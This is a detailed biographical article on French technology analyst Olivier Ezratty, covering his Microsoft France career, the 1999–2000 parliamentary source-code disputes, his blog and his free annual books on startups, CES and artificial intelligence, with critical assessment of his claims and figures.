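# Olivier Ezratty: from Microsoft France to independent technology analyst

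## Engineer, then Microsoft France executive, 1985 to 2005

Olivier Ezratty is a French software engineer who writes, teaches and advises on quantum technologies, which are computers, sensors and communication links that use quantum effects in matter and light. His main work is *Understanding Quantum Technologies*, a free book that reached 1,822 pages in its September 2026 edition. In *English bio and background* (2006), a page he last updated in October 2026, Ezratty also lists a research associate's post at EPITA, a French computing school, expert work for the public investment bank Bpifrance and, since March 2026, a seat on the European Quantum Computing Assessment Board. He began exploring quantum technologies in 2018, after two decades in the software industry, including fifteen years at Microsoft France, and thirteen years as an independent consultant and author.

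### École Centrale Paris and Sogitec

Ezratty graduated in 1985 from École Centrale Paris, one of the *grandes écoles*, selective French schools that train engineers and managers outside the ordinary universities. Founded in 1829, Centrale became known for training generalist engineers, who study across the sciences and often go on to run companies. It merged with Supélec in 2015 to form CentraleSupélec. Bernard Liautaud, later chairman of the software company Business Objects, was in the class a year ahead of Ezratty, as Ezratty mentions in *Rencontre avec Bernard Liautaud*, his 2006 interview for the alumni magazine.

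Ezratty began his career in 1985 at Sogitec, a subsidiary of the Dassault group, as a software engineer in electronic publishing. He rose to head the *service études* of its Communication Division. His English biography translates this term as "Research Department", but in a French software business it usually means the team that designs and develops programs.

By his account, he started Sogitec's development of graphical publishing software for Windows 1.0, the first version of Microsoft's system of windows and menus, which ran on top of the text-only MS-DOS and had few programs at the time. He says he also worked on SGML (Standard Generalized Markup Language), a way of storing documents by structure, in which a writer tags each passage as a chapter title, a warning, a part number and so on. A separate set of rules fixes which elements may appear and in what order. Other software sets how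 each element looks, so the same file can produce a printed manual and a version for the screen. HTML, the language of web pages, and XML, a simpler format for exchanging data, both grew out of SGML.

All of this comes from Ezratty himself, as does the longest account of the period, a video interview of two hours and seventeen minutes that he recorded with Godefroy Troude in February 2024. In *Revue de presse et événements*, Ezratty calls it one of his rare very personal interviews, covering his student years and his working life from the beginning. Troude published a transcript on his blog, with additions by Ezratty. Ezratty writes in the same entry that his books on quantum technologies, artificial intelligence and the CES electronics show follow a "pattern" that goes back several decades. He does not date the pattern to Sogitec there, but his first job was to build tools for producing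 documents, and he later wrote long documents for a living.

### Products, then communication, at Microsoft France

Ezratty joined Microsoft France in 1990 and moved from writing software to selling it. According to his *Bio en français*, he worked over the following years in every part of marketing: products, sales channels, markets, communication and press relations. He brought the first version of Visual Basic to the French market in 1991 and Windows NT in 1993. Microsoft's engineers in the United States had written both products.

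Both products mattered to the people he would later try to win over. Visual Basic let a programmer draw a window, place buttons and text boxes in it, and write a few lines of code for each event, such as a click. Many people who could not have programmed for Windows with the earlier tools could now do so. Windows NT was a new operating system for business computers and servers. Unlike the consumer versions of Windows, it did not depend on MS-DOS.

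In July 1998 he became marketing and communication director for the whole French subsidiary. He lists his duties as overhauling internal and external communication tools, introducing a new communication code, changing the company's outside agencies and reviewing its press relations. He also launched Windows 2000 and Office 2000, and prepared customers and partners for the euro and for the year 2000, when older programs that stored years as two digits risked misreading the date.

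Most of the outside evidence for Ezratty's time as director of communication comes from people who disliked Microsoft. The job involved answering for the company in public, and from late 1999 the French press had reason to call him because an American court was trying Microsoft for abuse of monopoly and members of the French parliament wanted to change the software the state used.

### The source-code dispute of 1999 and 2000

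Source code is the program text that programmers write and read. Microsoft kept its source code secret and sold only the compiled version, a file of machine instructions from which even an expert can recover little of the original. Free software developers publish their source code and let anyone use, change and redistribute it.

Senators Pierre Laffitte, René Trégouët and Guy-Pierre Cabanel introduced the first French bill on the matter. Bill no. 495 would have restricted state and local administrations to "software free of [IP] rights and whose source code is available", as translated in The Register's *French senators propose making open source compulsory*. The senators argued that citizens' access to public information should not depend on a software publisher's goodwill, and expected companies that dealt with the state to follow its example. Showing its code to officials would not have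 been enough for Microsoft to comply, because the software also had to be free of IP rights.

On 19 November 1999 the daily *Libération* covered the bill under the headline "Le Sénat met Microsoft au pilori" ("The Senate pillories Microsoft"). *3 sénateurs pour les logiciels libres* (Stoehr, 1999) recorded the headline the same day. Two weeks earlier the American judge Thomas Penfield Jackson had found that Microsoft abused its dominant position. *A blow to Microsoft's system* (Clarke and Gumbel, 1999) reported this finding alongside the company's estimated 95% share of the world's computers. Ezratty told *Libération* that he was ready to study making the source code of Microsoft products available to "technically independent authorities" acting for the government.

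The senators revised their bill over the winter and introduced a new text, no. 117, after closing a Senate online forum on the bill that had drawn 1,403 contributions and 102,000 views, according to *Evolution de la proposition de loi des Sénateurs Laffitte, Trégouët et Cabanel* (1999). Laffitte had met Richard Stallman, the American founder of the free-software movement, and Frédéric Couchet of the French association APRIL. Linux Today, relaying *The Register*, reported that some of the rewording came from that meeting, including the change from "free of rights" to software "the use and modification of which are free". The new text also provided for a state Free Software Agency.

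In February 2000 the three senators tried to add similar provisions to a bill on electronic signatures, then withdrew them (Joubert, 2000, *Signature électronique et logiciels libres au Sénat*). *Microsoft attaque la "loi Linux"* (2000), an anonymous post on the free-software site LinuxFR, relayed a ZDNet report that Microsoft was meanwhile working with the trade body Syntec to defeat the bill. The post does not name Ezratty.

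Microsoft scheduled a public online chat with Ezratty about its antitrust trial for 6 April 2000, three days after Judge Jackson ruled that the company had broken American competition law. *Microsoft s'explique !* (2000), an anonymous post on LinuxFR, announced the event and took it as proof that Microsoft was frightened. The writer invited readers to try running Microsoft's chat program under WINE, a tool for using Windows software on Linux, and to "have fun" with Mr. Ezratty. Though hostile, the post gives his full title as marketing and communication director for France, which confirms the position he claims. It was written before the chat, so it doesn't include his answers.

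The second bill came two weeks later from three Socialist members of the National Assembly, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, Christian Paul and Pierre Cohen. Public bodies would have to use open communication standards, meaning published rules for exchanging data that any supplier can follow, and software "which source code they can access". A third article gave everyone the right to develop compatible programs. Unlike the senators' text, the bill did not require public bodies to use free software, and this was the difference that mattered most to Microsoft. A company could keep its copyright, prices and public customers if it let those customers see the code.

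The deputies thought this would be easy to satisfy. In a press release dated 21 April, *French MPs propose to generalise the use of open standards*, Le Déaut (2000) asserted that most publishers of proprietary software, "including Microsoft", had publicly said they were ready to give the French administration access to their source code. Webster (2000), relaying *Wired News*, repeated the claim on 25 April.

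*Libération* printed Ezratty's reply a day later, according to LinuxFR's dating. He granted that the bill took account of "new issues" and called that legitimate, but said Microsoft's management "will not be ready to hand over its source code".

On 4 May 2000, an anonymous LinuxFR contributor put Ezratty's two remarks side by side in *La position de Microsoft évolue comme les saisons* ("Microsoft's position changes like the seasons") and asked readers which one they should believe.

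Taken literally, the statements are compatible. In November he offered only to study an arrangement for independent experts on a government assignment to see the code, which commits a company to very little. In April he was answering a bill that would have given access to every ministry, town hall and public establishment that used the software. A company can let a handful of experts inspect its code and still refuse to open it to thousands of customers. Offering inspection in response to the senators' bill was a way to address security worries without giving up ownership. The deputies' bill would also have made access to the code a legal condition of selling to the state.

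LinuxFR's contributor still had a point. The April quotation contains no exception for independent authorities, so a reader who remembered November would reasonably have concluded that the offer was gone. In November Ezratty described what he was ready to consider, while in April he reported what management would refuse. He may have suggested something in November that he, as a French marketing director, had no authority to grant. The deputies had claimed a readiness to open the code to the administration itself, which goes further than his November remark. If that remark was their evidence, they overstated it, since he had expressed only a readiness to study inspection by third parties.

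Both quotations are second-hand, so their wording may not be exact. LinuxFR took them, without the surrounding articles, from a message that Jean-Paul Smets had sent to the mailing list of AFUL, a French-speaking association of Linux users. Stoehr's post confirms that *Libération* covered the first bill on the day in question. For the second, Fermigier's *Proposition de loi Le Deaut* (2000) lists a *Libération* article among the press coverage, but the article's address contains the date 28 April, not 26 April. Either the newspaper returned to the subject within days or one of the dates is wrong. Fermigier also complained that many journalists were confusing open standards with free software, which leaves some doubt about which question Ezratty thought he was answering.

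The deputies softened their claim. In the official text of 30 May 2000, *Proposition de loi tendant à renforcer les libertés et la sécurité*, Le Déaut, Paul and colleagues (2000) wrote that "many" publishers were ready to supply their code, where the press release had said "most", and they no longer named Microsoft. Ezratty's refusal may explain the change, though they gave no reason in the text. A limited inspection might not have been enough for them anyway. The bill's second article calls only for public bodies to have access to the code, but in the explanatory statement the deputies argued that national security requires code open to the public, so that many independent experts around the world can examine it.

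Neither bill became law. APRIL thought the deputies' version too weak (Berger, 2000, *Réaction d'APRIL à la proposition de loi sur les systèmes ouverts*), and the government did not take it up. When asked about it, Michel Sapin, the minister for the civil service, announced that a member of parliament would study the whole subject of software and make proposals (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 2115*). A later official report on electronic administration, hosted by Vie publique, considered making free software compulsory by law and recommended a "strong but not compulsory" move toward it.

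### The developer division, 2001 to 2005

Neither of Ezratty's biographies mentions the dispute. His press list mentions it only in passing, in a line saying that his interviews at Microsoft dealt with .NET, free software and the various attacks and lawsuits against the company. But he dealt with much the same public in his next post. In May 2001 he became director of a new Developer and Enterprise Platform Division, which he set up in France. Its job was to persuade programmers, IT managers, software architects, software publishers, and people in universities and research to build on Microsoft's products. The English biography also lists startups.

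This work centered on .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building and running software. Programmers could write in any of several languages, which .NET translated into a common intermediate form. A program called the runtime then executed that form and handled tasks such as managing memory. All the languages shared a large library of ready-made functions. The main rival, Sun Microsystems' Java, worked on similar principles and already had a following in large companies and in teaching. Ezratty says that he launched .NET in France, signed partnerships with universities, research bodies and French software publishers, and saw the first big .NET projects at large companies through to completion.

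Ezratty says the division grew from 12 to 45 people in four years and .NET went from 0% to more than 30% of the market among developers in France. He cautions that the .NET figure comes from "various studies, necessarily open to dispute".

The warning is fair, because he names none of the studies, and a share "among developers" can mean those who work mainly in .NET or those who have used it at all, which would give very different totals. The starting point of zero is uninformative because the platform was new. Some of the growth must also have come from Visual Basic programmers whom Microsoft was steering toward its successor, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the division won over from Java or free software. The headcount is a simpler claim, which a manager would probably remember correctly, but he is the only source for it as well. He left Microsoft in 2005.

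## Leaving Microsoft and building an independent practice, from 2005

### A departure in two steps

Ezratty went on sabbatical from Microsoft around spring 2005 and announced on 6 May 2006, in the first post on his blog *Opinions Libres* ("free opinions"), that he had just left the company. A French sabbatical suspends an employment contract without ending it, which is probably why his biographies date his independent career from 2005 although he announced his departure a year later. In *Changement de décor*, Ezratty (2006) adds that people had been urging him to start a blog since his leave began, but he had not wanted to speak until he was entirely free.

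By then he had been working with startups for eight months. From September 2005 he advised U.lik, a website that recommended cultural products; Voluntis, which made software for monitoring patients with chronic illnesses; and ZapMeeting, which designed multimedia presentations for companies. Young graduates of Centrale, his own school, had founded Voluntis, and ZapMeeting's founder, Didier Langouet, was a former Microsoft colleague. Ezratty does not say whether any of the startups paid him. He also kept in touch with Microsoft, and in October 2005 took part in a software industry conference it organized in Paris.

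Ezratty wrote that he left because Microsoft did innovate, but the people who created its products worked in the United States, where for personal reasons he did not want to live, even temporarily. A director in France marketed what others had already designed, and he wanted to see where innovation started. *Forum sur Microsoft chez Challenges.fr* (Ezratty, 2008), an online question-and-answer session for the business magazine *Challenges*, gives his second account, from two years later. He said he had wanted to work on consumer technology with small companies but could not find such a job at Microsoft while staying in France for his family, and at 43 he thought fifteen years in one company was enough. He added that he had remained on good terms with Microsoft and his old colleagues. The two accounts agree, but he wrote both for a public that included those colleagues.

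### How *Opinions Libres* works

Ezratty is the site's only writer. He states in the blog's charter, *Positionnement*, that he refuses advertising, link exchanges and guest articles, and that he writes nothing on commission, for the blog or any other outlet. Other sites may republish his articles only with his consent, which he has given to *Challenges* and the technology news site Frenchweb. Readers can download his books and slides without giving a name or an email address, and he says in the site's legal notice, *Mentions légales et RGPD*, that he tracks only the total number of downloads. For his photo collection, however, he asks for an email address.

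In his first blog post, he divided bloggers' motives into a wish for recognition, sometimes mixed with a wish to help, and marketing. He admitted to all of them, including an "explicit" wish to make interesting people want to hire him. His rules against banner advertising and registration forms suit that purpose, because a consultant who sells advice loses little by turning down ads, and every free document that circulates may reach a future client.

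On his blog's second anniversary, Ezratty (2008) reported in *Leçons de deux ans de blogging* that he published about one long article a week and spent one to three hours on each. That estimate looks low for his longest posts, one of which fills thirteen pages as a PDF, although he often had one or two articles in preparation at once. He considered some of this work close to investigative journalism, as he compiled figures and compared sources when reporters had less and less time to do so. He stayed off Twitter because he thought it encouraged writers to react in real time rather than reflect. He later opened an account, and by 2012 the advertising executive Nicolas Bordas had included it in a list of 25 to follow on communication.

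His site's audience was small. Google Analytics counted between 5,000 and 10,000 unique visitors a month, and the number had been fairly stable for a year and a half. His hosting company's statistics showed more than 70,000, but he discounted that number because it included automated programs that copy or index web pages. Search engines brought 42% of the traffic and links from other sites 33%. About 22% of visits came from outside France, led by Belgium and Canada.

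Ezratty used comments, messages and traffic data to work out roughly who his readers were. They included employees of large companies, teachers and students in higher education, technology entrepreneurs and their investors, and staff of public bodies. Dozens of former Microsoft colleagues read him but did not comment, even though they could have done so anonymously. His posts on Microsoft, Google, Windows Vista, Ubuntu Linux and digital photography attracted the most attention, along with his reports on the CES electronics show. Readers were less interested in his articles on economics.

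The blog's value to Ezratty as a consultant depended more on who read it than on how many people did. He called it a very useful marketing investment because potential clients could look him up there and it balanced his free work against his paid consulting, audits and talks. Students and young founders wrote to him about their projects. He passed most of them on to other people and organizations and occasionally took one up himself. He gave no revenue figure and named no client who had found him through the blog, so the commercial benefit is plausible but rests on his word.

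### Writing about a former employer

New readers expected Ezratty to cover Microsoft, among other subjects, and he set limits early on how he would do so. In July 2006, in *Sources d'information sur Microsoft*, he promised to keep "decoding" the company while respecting a duty of reserve and not disparaging his former employer. He planned to write about its management culture, organization and disputes with competitors and regulators, and to leave product strategy to specialists. He already believed that journalists often saw elaborate schemes where the truth was simpler.

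A series that December on Microsoft's big product launches shows what he had in mind. The company was about to release Windows Vista and Office 2007. In the last part, in *Décrypter Microsoft*, Ezratty argued that much of a launch's success depended on contests the public hardly noticed. One was between Microsoft's Open XML file format and the OpenDocument format used by free office software. Another was informing regulators, and groups concerned with privacy or children, before they objected. He added an insider's memories, such as a power cut on stage at the Paris launch of Windows NT in 1993, which let the presenters show how quickly the system restarted. With mild irony, he wondered by what measure Microsoft was calling Vista its greatest launch ever.

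Ezratty's 2007 posts were more contentious because they dealt with public policy. In June he appeared on the television channel LCI with Alexandre Zapolski, head of the free-software services company Linagora, who said free software had created tens of thousands of French jobs and that their number was growing by more than 70% a year. Frustrated by the short speaking time, Ezratty answered at length on his blog. In *Industrie du logiciel libre ou artisanat ?*, he accepted that many people worked with free software, and even put the total higher, at nearly 75,000, but denied that most of these jobs were new. French computer services as a whole had grown by only 6.5% in 2006, so most of the growth in free-software jobs had to come from people moving to Linux from older systems, such as Unix and Novell's NetWare.

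His estimate of 75,000 is unreliable. He took free software's share of servers, about 27%, and applied roughly that proportion to all employment in computer services, much of which has little to do with servers. The trade body Syntec put free-software services at 1.4% of the total, a figure he cited but thought far too low. His main argument does not depend on the estimate, however. If the whole sector is growing by 6.5%, free-software jobs within it cannot be growing by 70% unless they are a tiny part of the sector or are drawing people from the rest of it.

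He then turned to Zapolski's proposal for a free-software *pôle de compétitivité*, a state-backed cluster of companies and laboratories. Most French free-software companies sold installation and maintenance. Each new contract required more staff, so profit margins hardly rose with sales, whereas a software publisher could write a program once and sell it around the world. Ezratty concluded that the state should support software in general, without favoring free software, because exports would do more for the French economy than local services. He did not mention that a ministry also improves the trade balance when it pays a French service company instead of buying American licenses. Microsoft would often have been the American supplier most affected.

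He also criticized Microsoft in the same post. He called studies it had commissioned from the research firm IDC on the jobs Vista would create as misplaced as the free-software figures. He wrote that Microsoft's prices had tended to rise over six years, that its new licensing terms of 2001 had led customers to seriously consider free alternatives, and that its recent friendliness toward free software was *realpolitik*.

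In October he criticized the European Commission's sanctions against Microsoft, which the EU's Court of First Instance had just upheld. They required the company to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player and to give competitors the documentation they needed to make their servers work with Windows. In *Illusions de la Commission Européenne sur Microsoft*, Ezratty (2007) argued that such measures gave an illusion of regulation while market forces did the actual regulating. The reduced Windows cost the same as the full version, and there was no demand for it. The Firefox browser had taken 25% to 30% of usage from Internet Explorer, although none of the Commission's measures concerned browsers. He estimated that antitrust cases had cost Microsoft more than $8.3 billion since 2000. About $900 million had gone to the Commission, and much of the rest to American competitors in settlements.

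The Media Player example is convincing, but the Firefox example supports his argument less than he wanted. Microsoft was under supervision in the United States after a 2002 settlement, which he mentioned elsewhere in the post, but he did not consider whether this discouraged it from fighting the new browser harder. He also conceded that the cases had pushed Microsoft to document its software better, make it more modular and use more open formats. Those changes could help competitors over time even if market shares had not yet moved. He thought the real cause of Microsoft's slowdown was its own size. One of the weaknesses he listed was the concentration of its developers on the American west coast, which had also led him to leave. He advised Europe to try to build its own Microsofts, on the model of Nokia, SAP or Dassault Systèmes, instead of trying to weaken the original little by little.

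By the *Challenges* forum of July 2008, Ezratty was speaking quite freely about Microsoft's leaders. He thought Steve Ballmer was a good chief executive on the whole, but clumsy in public, intimidating to some of his staff and too slow to remove weak ones. He found Bill Gates cold and overrated as a manager. He considered Vista a blunder, which Microsoft seemed to have recognized, and thought the company would find it very hard to catch up with Google in search. When a reader asked whether to switch to Linux, Ezratty joked that he would say no to avoid a quarrel with his former colleagues, then answered that Linux could suit people who mainly used the web. He used Ubuntu to develop the blog and Vista for everything else.

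His promised restraint shows mostly in what he said about France. When a reader suggested that the atmosphere at Microsoft France was detestable, he replied that it depended on the team and the manager, as in any company. He called the launch of the 2001 licensing terms disastrous without adding that he had been a director of the French subsidiary that year. He criticized headquarters, products and the effects of the company's size, and he took his antitrust figures from Microsoft's published accounts. On policy he stayed close to the positions he had defended as an executive in 2000, still opposing special treatment for free software and doubting that governments could usefully regulate Windows. He argued these views in detail and often criticized Microsoft in doing so, but readers in 2007 had good reason to take his past employment there into account.

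### Clients, teaching and public roles

Ezratty earned his living from consulting, talks and training. In his French biography, he names several dozen clients since 2005, including the broadcaster TF1, the telephone operators Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom, the manufacturers Schneider Electric and Seb, and banks such as Société Générale. He helped them plan products, assess competitors and choose partners. He also appraised startups for investment funds and served as an expert at the startup accelerator Wilco. His specialties changed with the industry, from digital television (2005 to 2013) to connected objects, medical technology and artificial intelligence.

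The client list gives no dates, fees or length of engagement, and it mixes consulting with talks and training, so a company on it may have hired him for anything from an afternoon to several months. Crédit Agricole is on the list, for example, but the one early job for the bank that he describes is a course at its internal training institute. In November 2012 the magazine *01 Business & Technologies* placed him in the consultant category of its list of 100 people advancing digital technology in France. Ezratty notes this in his press list and complains that the magazine left out his free guide for startups.

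The missing dates also matter for the blog. In his charter he rules out articles that someone has paid for, but has no rule for articles about companies that pay him for something else. For instance, he commented in the press on Orange's investment in the video site Dailymotion in January 2011, and the client list doesn't show whether Orange was a client at the time.

Ezratty began teaching during his sabbatical year or soon after. He taught innovation strategy to computing students at Centrale. In June 2006 he lectured in the MBA program at HEC, a leading French business school, on anticipating crises, a subject he knew from answering for Microsoft during its antitrust trial. He later taught at Sciences Po, the Gobelins school and several other institutions. From late 2017 to late 2021 he ran a two-day course on artificial intelligence for Cap Gemini Institut.

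Public bodies also hired or consulted him. The most important was Bpifrance, which lends to French companies, buys stakes in them and finances innovation. It took over the work of an earlier agency, Oséo. In a February 2009 post, Ezratty had criticized Oséo over changes to its aid for startups, and *Le Monde* took up the theme the same month. Bpifrance later had him assess startups and in 2016 published a shortened version of his startup guide.

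He also says he has advised ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, since 2016, first on its strategic council and then on its scientific council. Arcep (2023) describes a scientific committee, with members from telecoms and other fields, that helps it think about how networks may change over five to ten years. This is probably the body he means, but the announcement does not name its members. The committee's advisory role limits any conflict with his work for the operators that ARCEP regulates.

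Outside his paid work, Ezratty launched *Quelques Femmes du Numérique !* ("Some Women in Digital") with the entrepreneur Marie-Anne Magnac in October 2012. The project used portraits of women to give girls role models in technology. Ezratty's *L'opération "Quelques Femmes du Numérique !"* (2012) describes a first Paris exhibition of 42 framed photographs and about 150 more on screens, with Orange and HP among the sponsors. The project became a nonprofit association in 2016. *Quelques Femmes du Numerique*, MyFrenchLife's interview with the two founders, puts the number of women in the project at more than 450, and Ezratty later put it at nearly 800.

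## The free annual books on startups, CES and artificial intelligence, 2006 to 2021

While consulting and teaching, Ezratty wrote three series of books in French and gave them away as PDFs on his blog. He published the Startup Guide (*Guide des Startups*) from 2006 to 2019, a report on the CES electronics show every January from 2006 to 2020, and *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The Uses of Artificial Intelligence") in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. The last Startup Guide had 548 pages, the last CES report 366 and the last book on artificial intelligence 742.

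### How he made the books and what they earned

Ezratty said in 2024 that his books had followed a "pattern" for decades, and these series are the clearest example of it. He surveyed a whole field for people who had to make decisions in it, published the survey for free, revised it on a schedule and used it to get speaking, teaching and consulting work.

In *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle 2018*, Ezratty (2018) describes what he calls his "squirrel and nuts" method, in which he saves news on the subject throughout the year and goes through it when he writes. He also searches startup databases, scientific papers, university courses, analysts' reports and videos. He collected more than 1,500 documents for that edition but conceded that his coverage was still incomplete. This method may miss organizations that don't send out announcements. In *Guide des Startups 2019*, Ezratty (2019)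 suggested that the organizations he had missed had perhaps not publicized themselves enough.

By 2019 the revisions filled most of the year. Ezratty worked on the CES report in December and January, and started on the Startup Guide in late February. From early August to mid-November he updated his book on artificial intelligence, *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle 2019* (Ezratty, 2019), and in September he also published a book on quantum computing. He revised nearly every page each time and usually added more than he cut. Outside readers checked the drafts, and in *Rapport CES 2020*, Ezratty (2020) thanks 17 of them, including Godefroy Troude, who later recorded the long interview about his career. He kept correcting the file after publication, so he asked people to link to his blog instead of posting copies, which also let him count the downloads.

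The CES report brought in the most obvious income. Ezratty wrote that he could give his books away only because enough companies then paid him to present the report to their staff, in sessions of one to three hours. He said there were no conflicts of interest "in general", but he did not name the companies. Ezratty (2014) wrote in *Guide des Startups 2014* that the Startup Guide brought him no consulting or speaking work, but it helped him discover young companies, which was useful in advising digital media clients.

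### The Startup Guide

The Startup Guide is a manual for founders. The first part explains how to create a company, from finding an idea and recruiting a team to choosing a business model and raising money. The rest describes the help available in France from incubators, investment funds, public grants, tax relief and the startup programs of large companies. Founders kept asking Ezratty to list their startups in it. He answered that it was no more a directory of startups than the *Guide du Routard*, a French travel guide for backpackers, is a directory of backpackers.

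Other people wrote part of the text, usually as signed boxes on their own specialty. In *Guide des Startups 17ème*, Ezratty (2013) counted 27 contributors, including the designer Jean-Louis Fréchin on design and Rémy Taillefer on the lessons of a business failure. By 2019 there were nearly 60, including proofreaders. *Guide des startups 2016* says that contributors had offered most of the boxes themselves (Ezratty, 2016).

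Many contributors made their living from startups. Those who joined in 2019 included Jacques Froissant of the recruitment firm Altaïde and Philippe Herbert of the investment fund Kreaxi. The Guide had no sponsors, and Ezratty joked that he ran organizations' descriptions of themselves through a home-made algorithm to remove the marketing. Even so, a signed text in a guide that thousands of founders downloaded was good publicity for a recruiter or an investor.

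The Guide doubled in length between 2012 and 2019, which Ezratty attributed mainly to the growing number of organizations that helped startups. When it reached 506 pages, Ezratty (2018) wrote in *Guide des Startups 2018* that a small part of the increase came from a more open layout.

| Edition | Date | Pages | Downloads he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | April 2012 | 274 | – |
| 17th | March 2013 | 304 | – |
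| 18th | March 2014 | 326 | 18,982 |
| 19th | March 2015 | 360 | 23,816 |
| 20th | March 2016 | 394 | 34,338 |
| 21st | April 2017 | 442 | – |
| 22nd | April 2018 | 506 | – |
| 23rd | May 2019 | 548 | – |

Until 2012 Ezratty updated the Guide about twice a year. The gap before the 17th edition was longer, mainly because of the "pigeons" affair. In autumn 2012 company founders calling themselves *pigeons*, French slang for people who are easily cheated, protested against a government plan to raise taxes on the sale of their shares. The dispute left the tax rules uncertain until parliament passed the budget law in December, and Ezratty then had to write his CES report. When the Guide came out in March 2013, he judged that the law now treated founders more or less properly but gave private investors little reason to back them. From then on he published one edition a year.

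The short version of the Guide that Bpifrance published in May 2016 was called *Génération Start-up* (Ezratty, 2019, *Rapport CES 2019*). Ezratty described the full Guide as free of public subsidy, and nothing contradicts him. But the Guide also covered Bpifrance, so he was explaining to founders how to get money from an institution he worked with.

His download figures are harder to accept. Ezratty began counting precisely in September 2011 and had reached 34,630 by March 2014, or about 13,400 a year. Later editions did better, and *Guide des startups 2017* (Ezratty, 2017) reported a record 34,338 for the 2016 edition. His counts total about 112,000 up to April 2017. But in May 2019 he gave a total of more than 400,000 since the Guide began, a figure he repeats in his English biography.

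The total would be only a little over 300,000 if people had downloaded the Guide at the same rate from 2006 to 2011 as in the next two and a half years, and if the 2017 and 2018 editions had each gained 44% on the one before, as the 2016 edition had. For the total to pass 400,000, the early editions must have been much more popular than those of 2011 to 2014, or the last ones must have far outdone the 2016 edition, unless the older counts included automated programs, as his hosting company's visitor statistics did. The Guide clearly had a large readership for a French business manual, and the business daily *Les Echos* covered the 2019 edition, but the counts for single editions are safer to quote than the total.

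In his French biography, Ezratty dates the Guide from 2005 to 2019 and counts 22 editions, but in the posts that announced it, he dates it from 2006 and numbers the last edition the 23rd. The posts are more likely to be right, because he numbered the editions without a gap from 2013 onward and celebrated the Guide's tenth year in 2016.

He does not seem to have planned to stop in 2019. In January 2020 he still listed the Guide among the projects he wanted more time for. He later added a note to the 2019 post saying that this edition was the last and that he now worked only on quantum technologies. In 2017 he had joked about a future competition to find a successor, but he did not name one in the note.

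### The CES reports

CES, the Consumer Electronics Show, is a trade fair held in Las Vegas each January, where companies present products from televisions to cars. Ezratty (2020), in *Premiers retours du CES 2020*, put that year's show at 4,400 stands spread over 250,000 square meters. He watched the keynote speeches after he got home rather than in person. He walked the halls with different companions, including three members of the French parliament, and took photographs as "visual notes". He visited the Central Hall on Friday morning, when it was almost empty and the demonstrators had time to talk.

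Microsoft turned him away from its showroom despite his fifteen years at the company, so he announced that he would write nothing about what it was doing at the show. His annoyance is understandable, but the omission left a gap in a survey that was supposed to cover the whole industry.

He published his first impressions as an article and the full report on 27 January. Much of the report came from the previous year's news, because companies do not save all their announcements for CES. He arranged it in the order technology develops, from research through components and infrastructure, such as telephone networks, to products. His standard example was the smartphone, whose features depend on the previous year's progress in processors, screens and batteries. The 2020 edition therefore had a long chapter on batteries. It also had a section on the show's silliest products, with a new category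 for "quantum washing", the use of the word "quantum" to sell things that have little to do with quantum physics, such as a blood-sugar meter called Gluco Quantum.

Ezratty thought several of the main attractions overrated:

- **8K televisions.** The eye cannot make out the extra detail on a medium-sized screen, and the move to the previous format, 4K, was still under way.
- **Folding screens.** The phones cost too much and were not very practical, and Samsung had sold only half a million in 2019. The laptops needed a separate keyboard.
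- **Samsung's Neon.** These were life-size human avatars on giant screens. He guessed that Samsung had combined 3D scans of real people with software that added expressions and speech, and had probably oversold the result.
- **LG's four stages of artificial intelligence.** LG described a progression from "efficiency" to "exploration". He called it waffle, since the products behind it were refrigerators, washing machines, robot vacuum cleaners and televisions.
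- **3D printers for the home.** He considered them toys, though he recommended professional models for making prototypes.

He gave reasons that readers could check, such as sales, prices and the limits of eyesight. In Neon's case, he admitted that he also disliked the idea of machines substituting for human company.

Until 2020 Ezratty also coached the startups that Business France, the state agency for exports and foreign investment, selected to exhibit at CES. He covered the French exhibitors in detail in his reports, and he criticized the program even though he took part in it. He counted 297 French exhibitors in 2020, down from 438 the year before. More than two-thirds of the 2019 exhibitors had not come back, and he thought this was mostly because they had had no success. Business France had taken charge of the regional delegations that year, and he doubted that this had improved the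 quality of the startups. He also thought France had been sending far too many companies. Business France nevertheless helped organize his largest public talk on the 2020 show, in a Paris hall with 450 seats.

The 2020 CES report was the fifteenth and last. The previous fourteen totalled 4,661 pages. Ezratty wanted to spend the time on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and energy, and he no longer liked being labelled a "CES specialist". He was also tired of an industry that seemed to him increasingly out of step with the problems humanity had to solve. He had less to report, too, because sales of cameras, computers, tablets, televisions and smartphones were all falling and no new product had replaced the smartphone. He offered to share his methods with anyone who wanted to continue the series. He still commented on CES in the press in 2021 and wrote an article on the 2022 show.

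### *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle*

The series on artificial intelligence began with nine blog articles in spring 2016, after the Go-playing program AlphaGo had made the subject fashionable. Ezratty collected them that May in *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* (2016). *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) followed a year and a half later. It corrected what he admitted were many errors and focused on what companies could do with the tools they already had.

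The 2017 book had 362 pages in eight parts. He explained the field's history, algorithms and hardware, then described uses common to most businesses, such as image recognition, followed by uses in specific industries. He finished with the suppliers, the effects on jobs and society, and advice on choosing projects and finding skilled staff. Readers downloaded the book more than 32,000 times in about a year. The 2018 edition had 522 pages, even in smaller type, and covered six more industries, including construction and telecoms. The 2019 edition had 624 pages and 2,380 links to sources.

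He also condensed the book into a two-day course at Cap Gemini Institut, adding exercises in choosing projects for a company. He first taught it on 27 and 28 November 2017 and then about four times a year until late 2021. Two of the Paris sessions in late 2018 sold out. *Conférences* lists shorter talks he gave to companies, including Cisco and the operator of Lyon's airports in 2019.

In 2017, Ezratty wanted to give companies realistic expectations of artificial intelligence by stressing its limits. He denied that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples, was as miraculous or universal as its promoters claimed. In *Douze mythes de l’intelligence artificielle*, an article from that autumn, he argued that such a network had only a statistical view of what it analyzed, with no grasp of meaning, and could solve only certain classes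 of problems. He added that the best systems combined deep learning with other techniques, such as explicit rules, and that machines could not yet reason by analogy, although researchers were working on it.

This was a fair description of 2017, when a network typically did one job, such as recognizing images, after long training, but it is badly out of date now. By late 2026, general-purpose models built on deep learning could write software, carry out long tasks and solve famous open problems in mathematics. Ezratty allowed for progress by writing "yet" and referring to the current state of the art. But he also wrote that artificial intelligence was not about to gain the powers people credited it with, and he was wrong about many of them. His point about combining techniques has lasted better, since today's models often use search engines, calculators and proof checkers.

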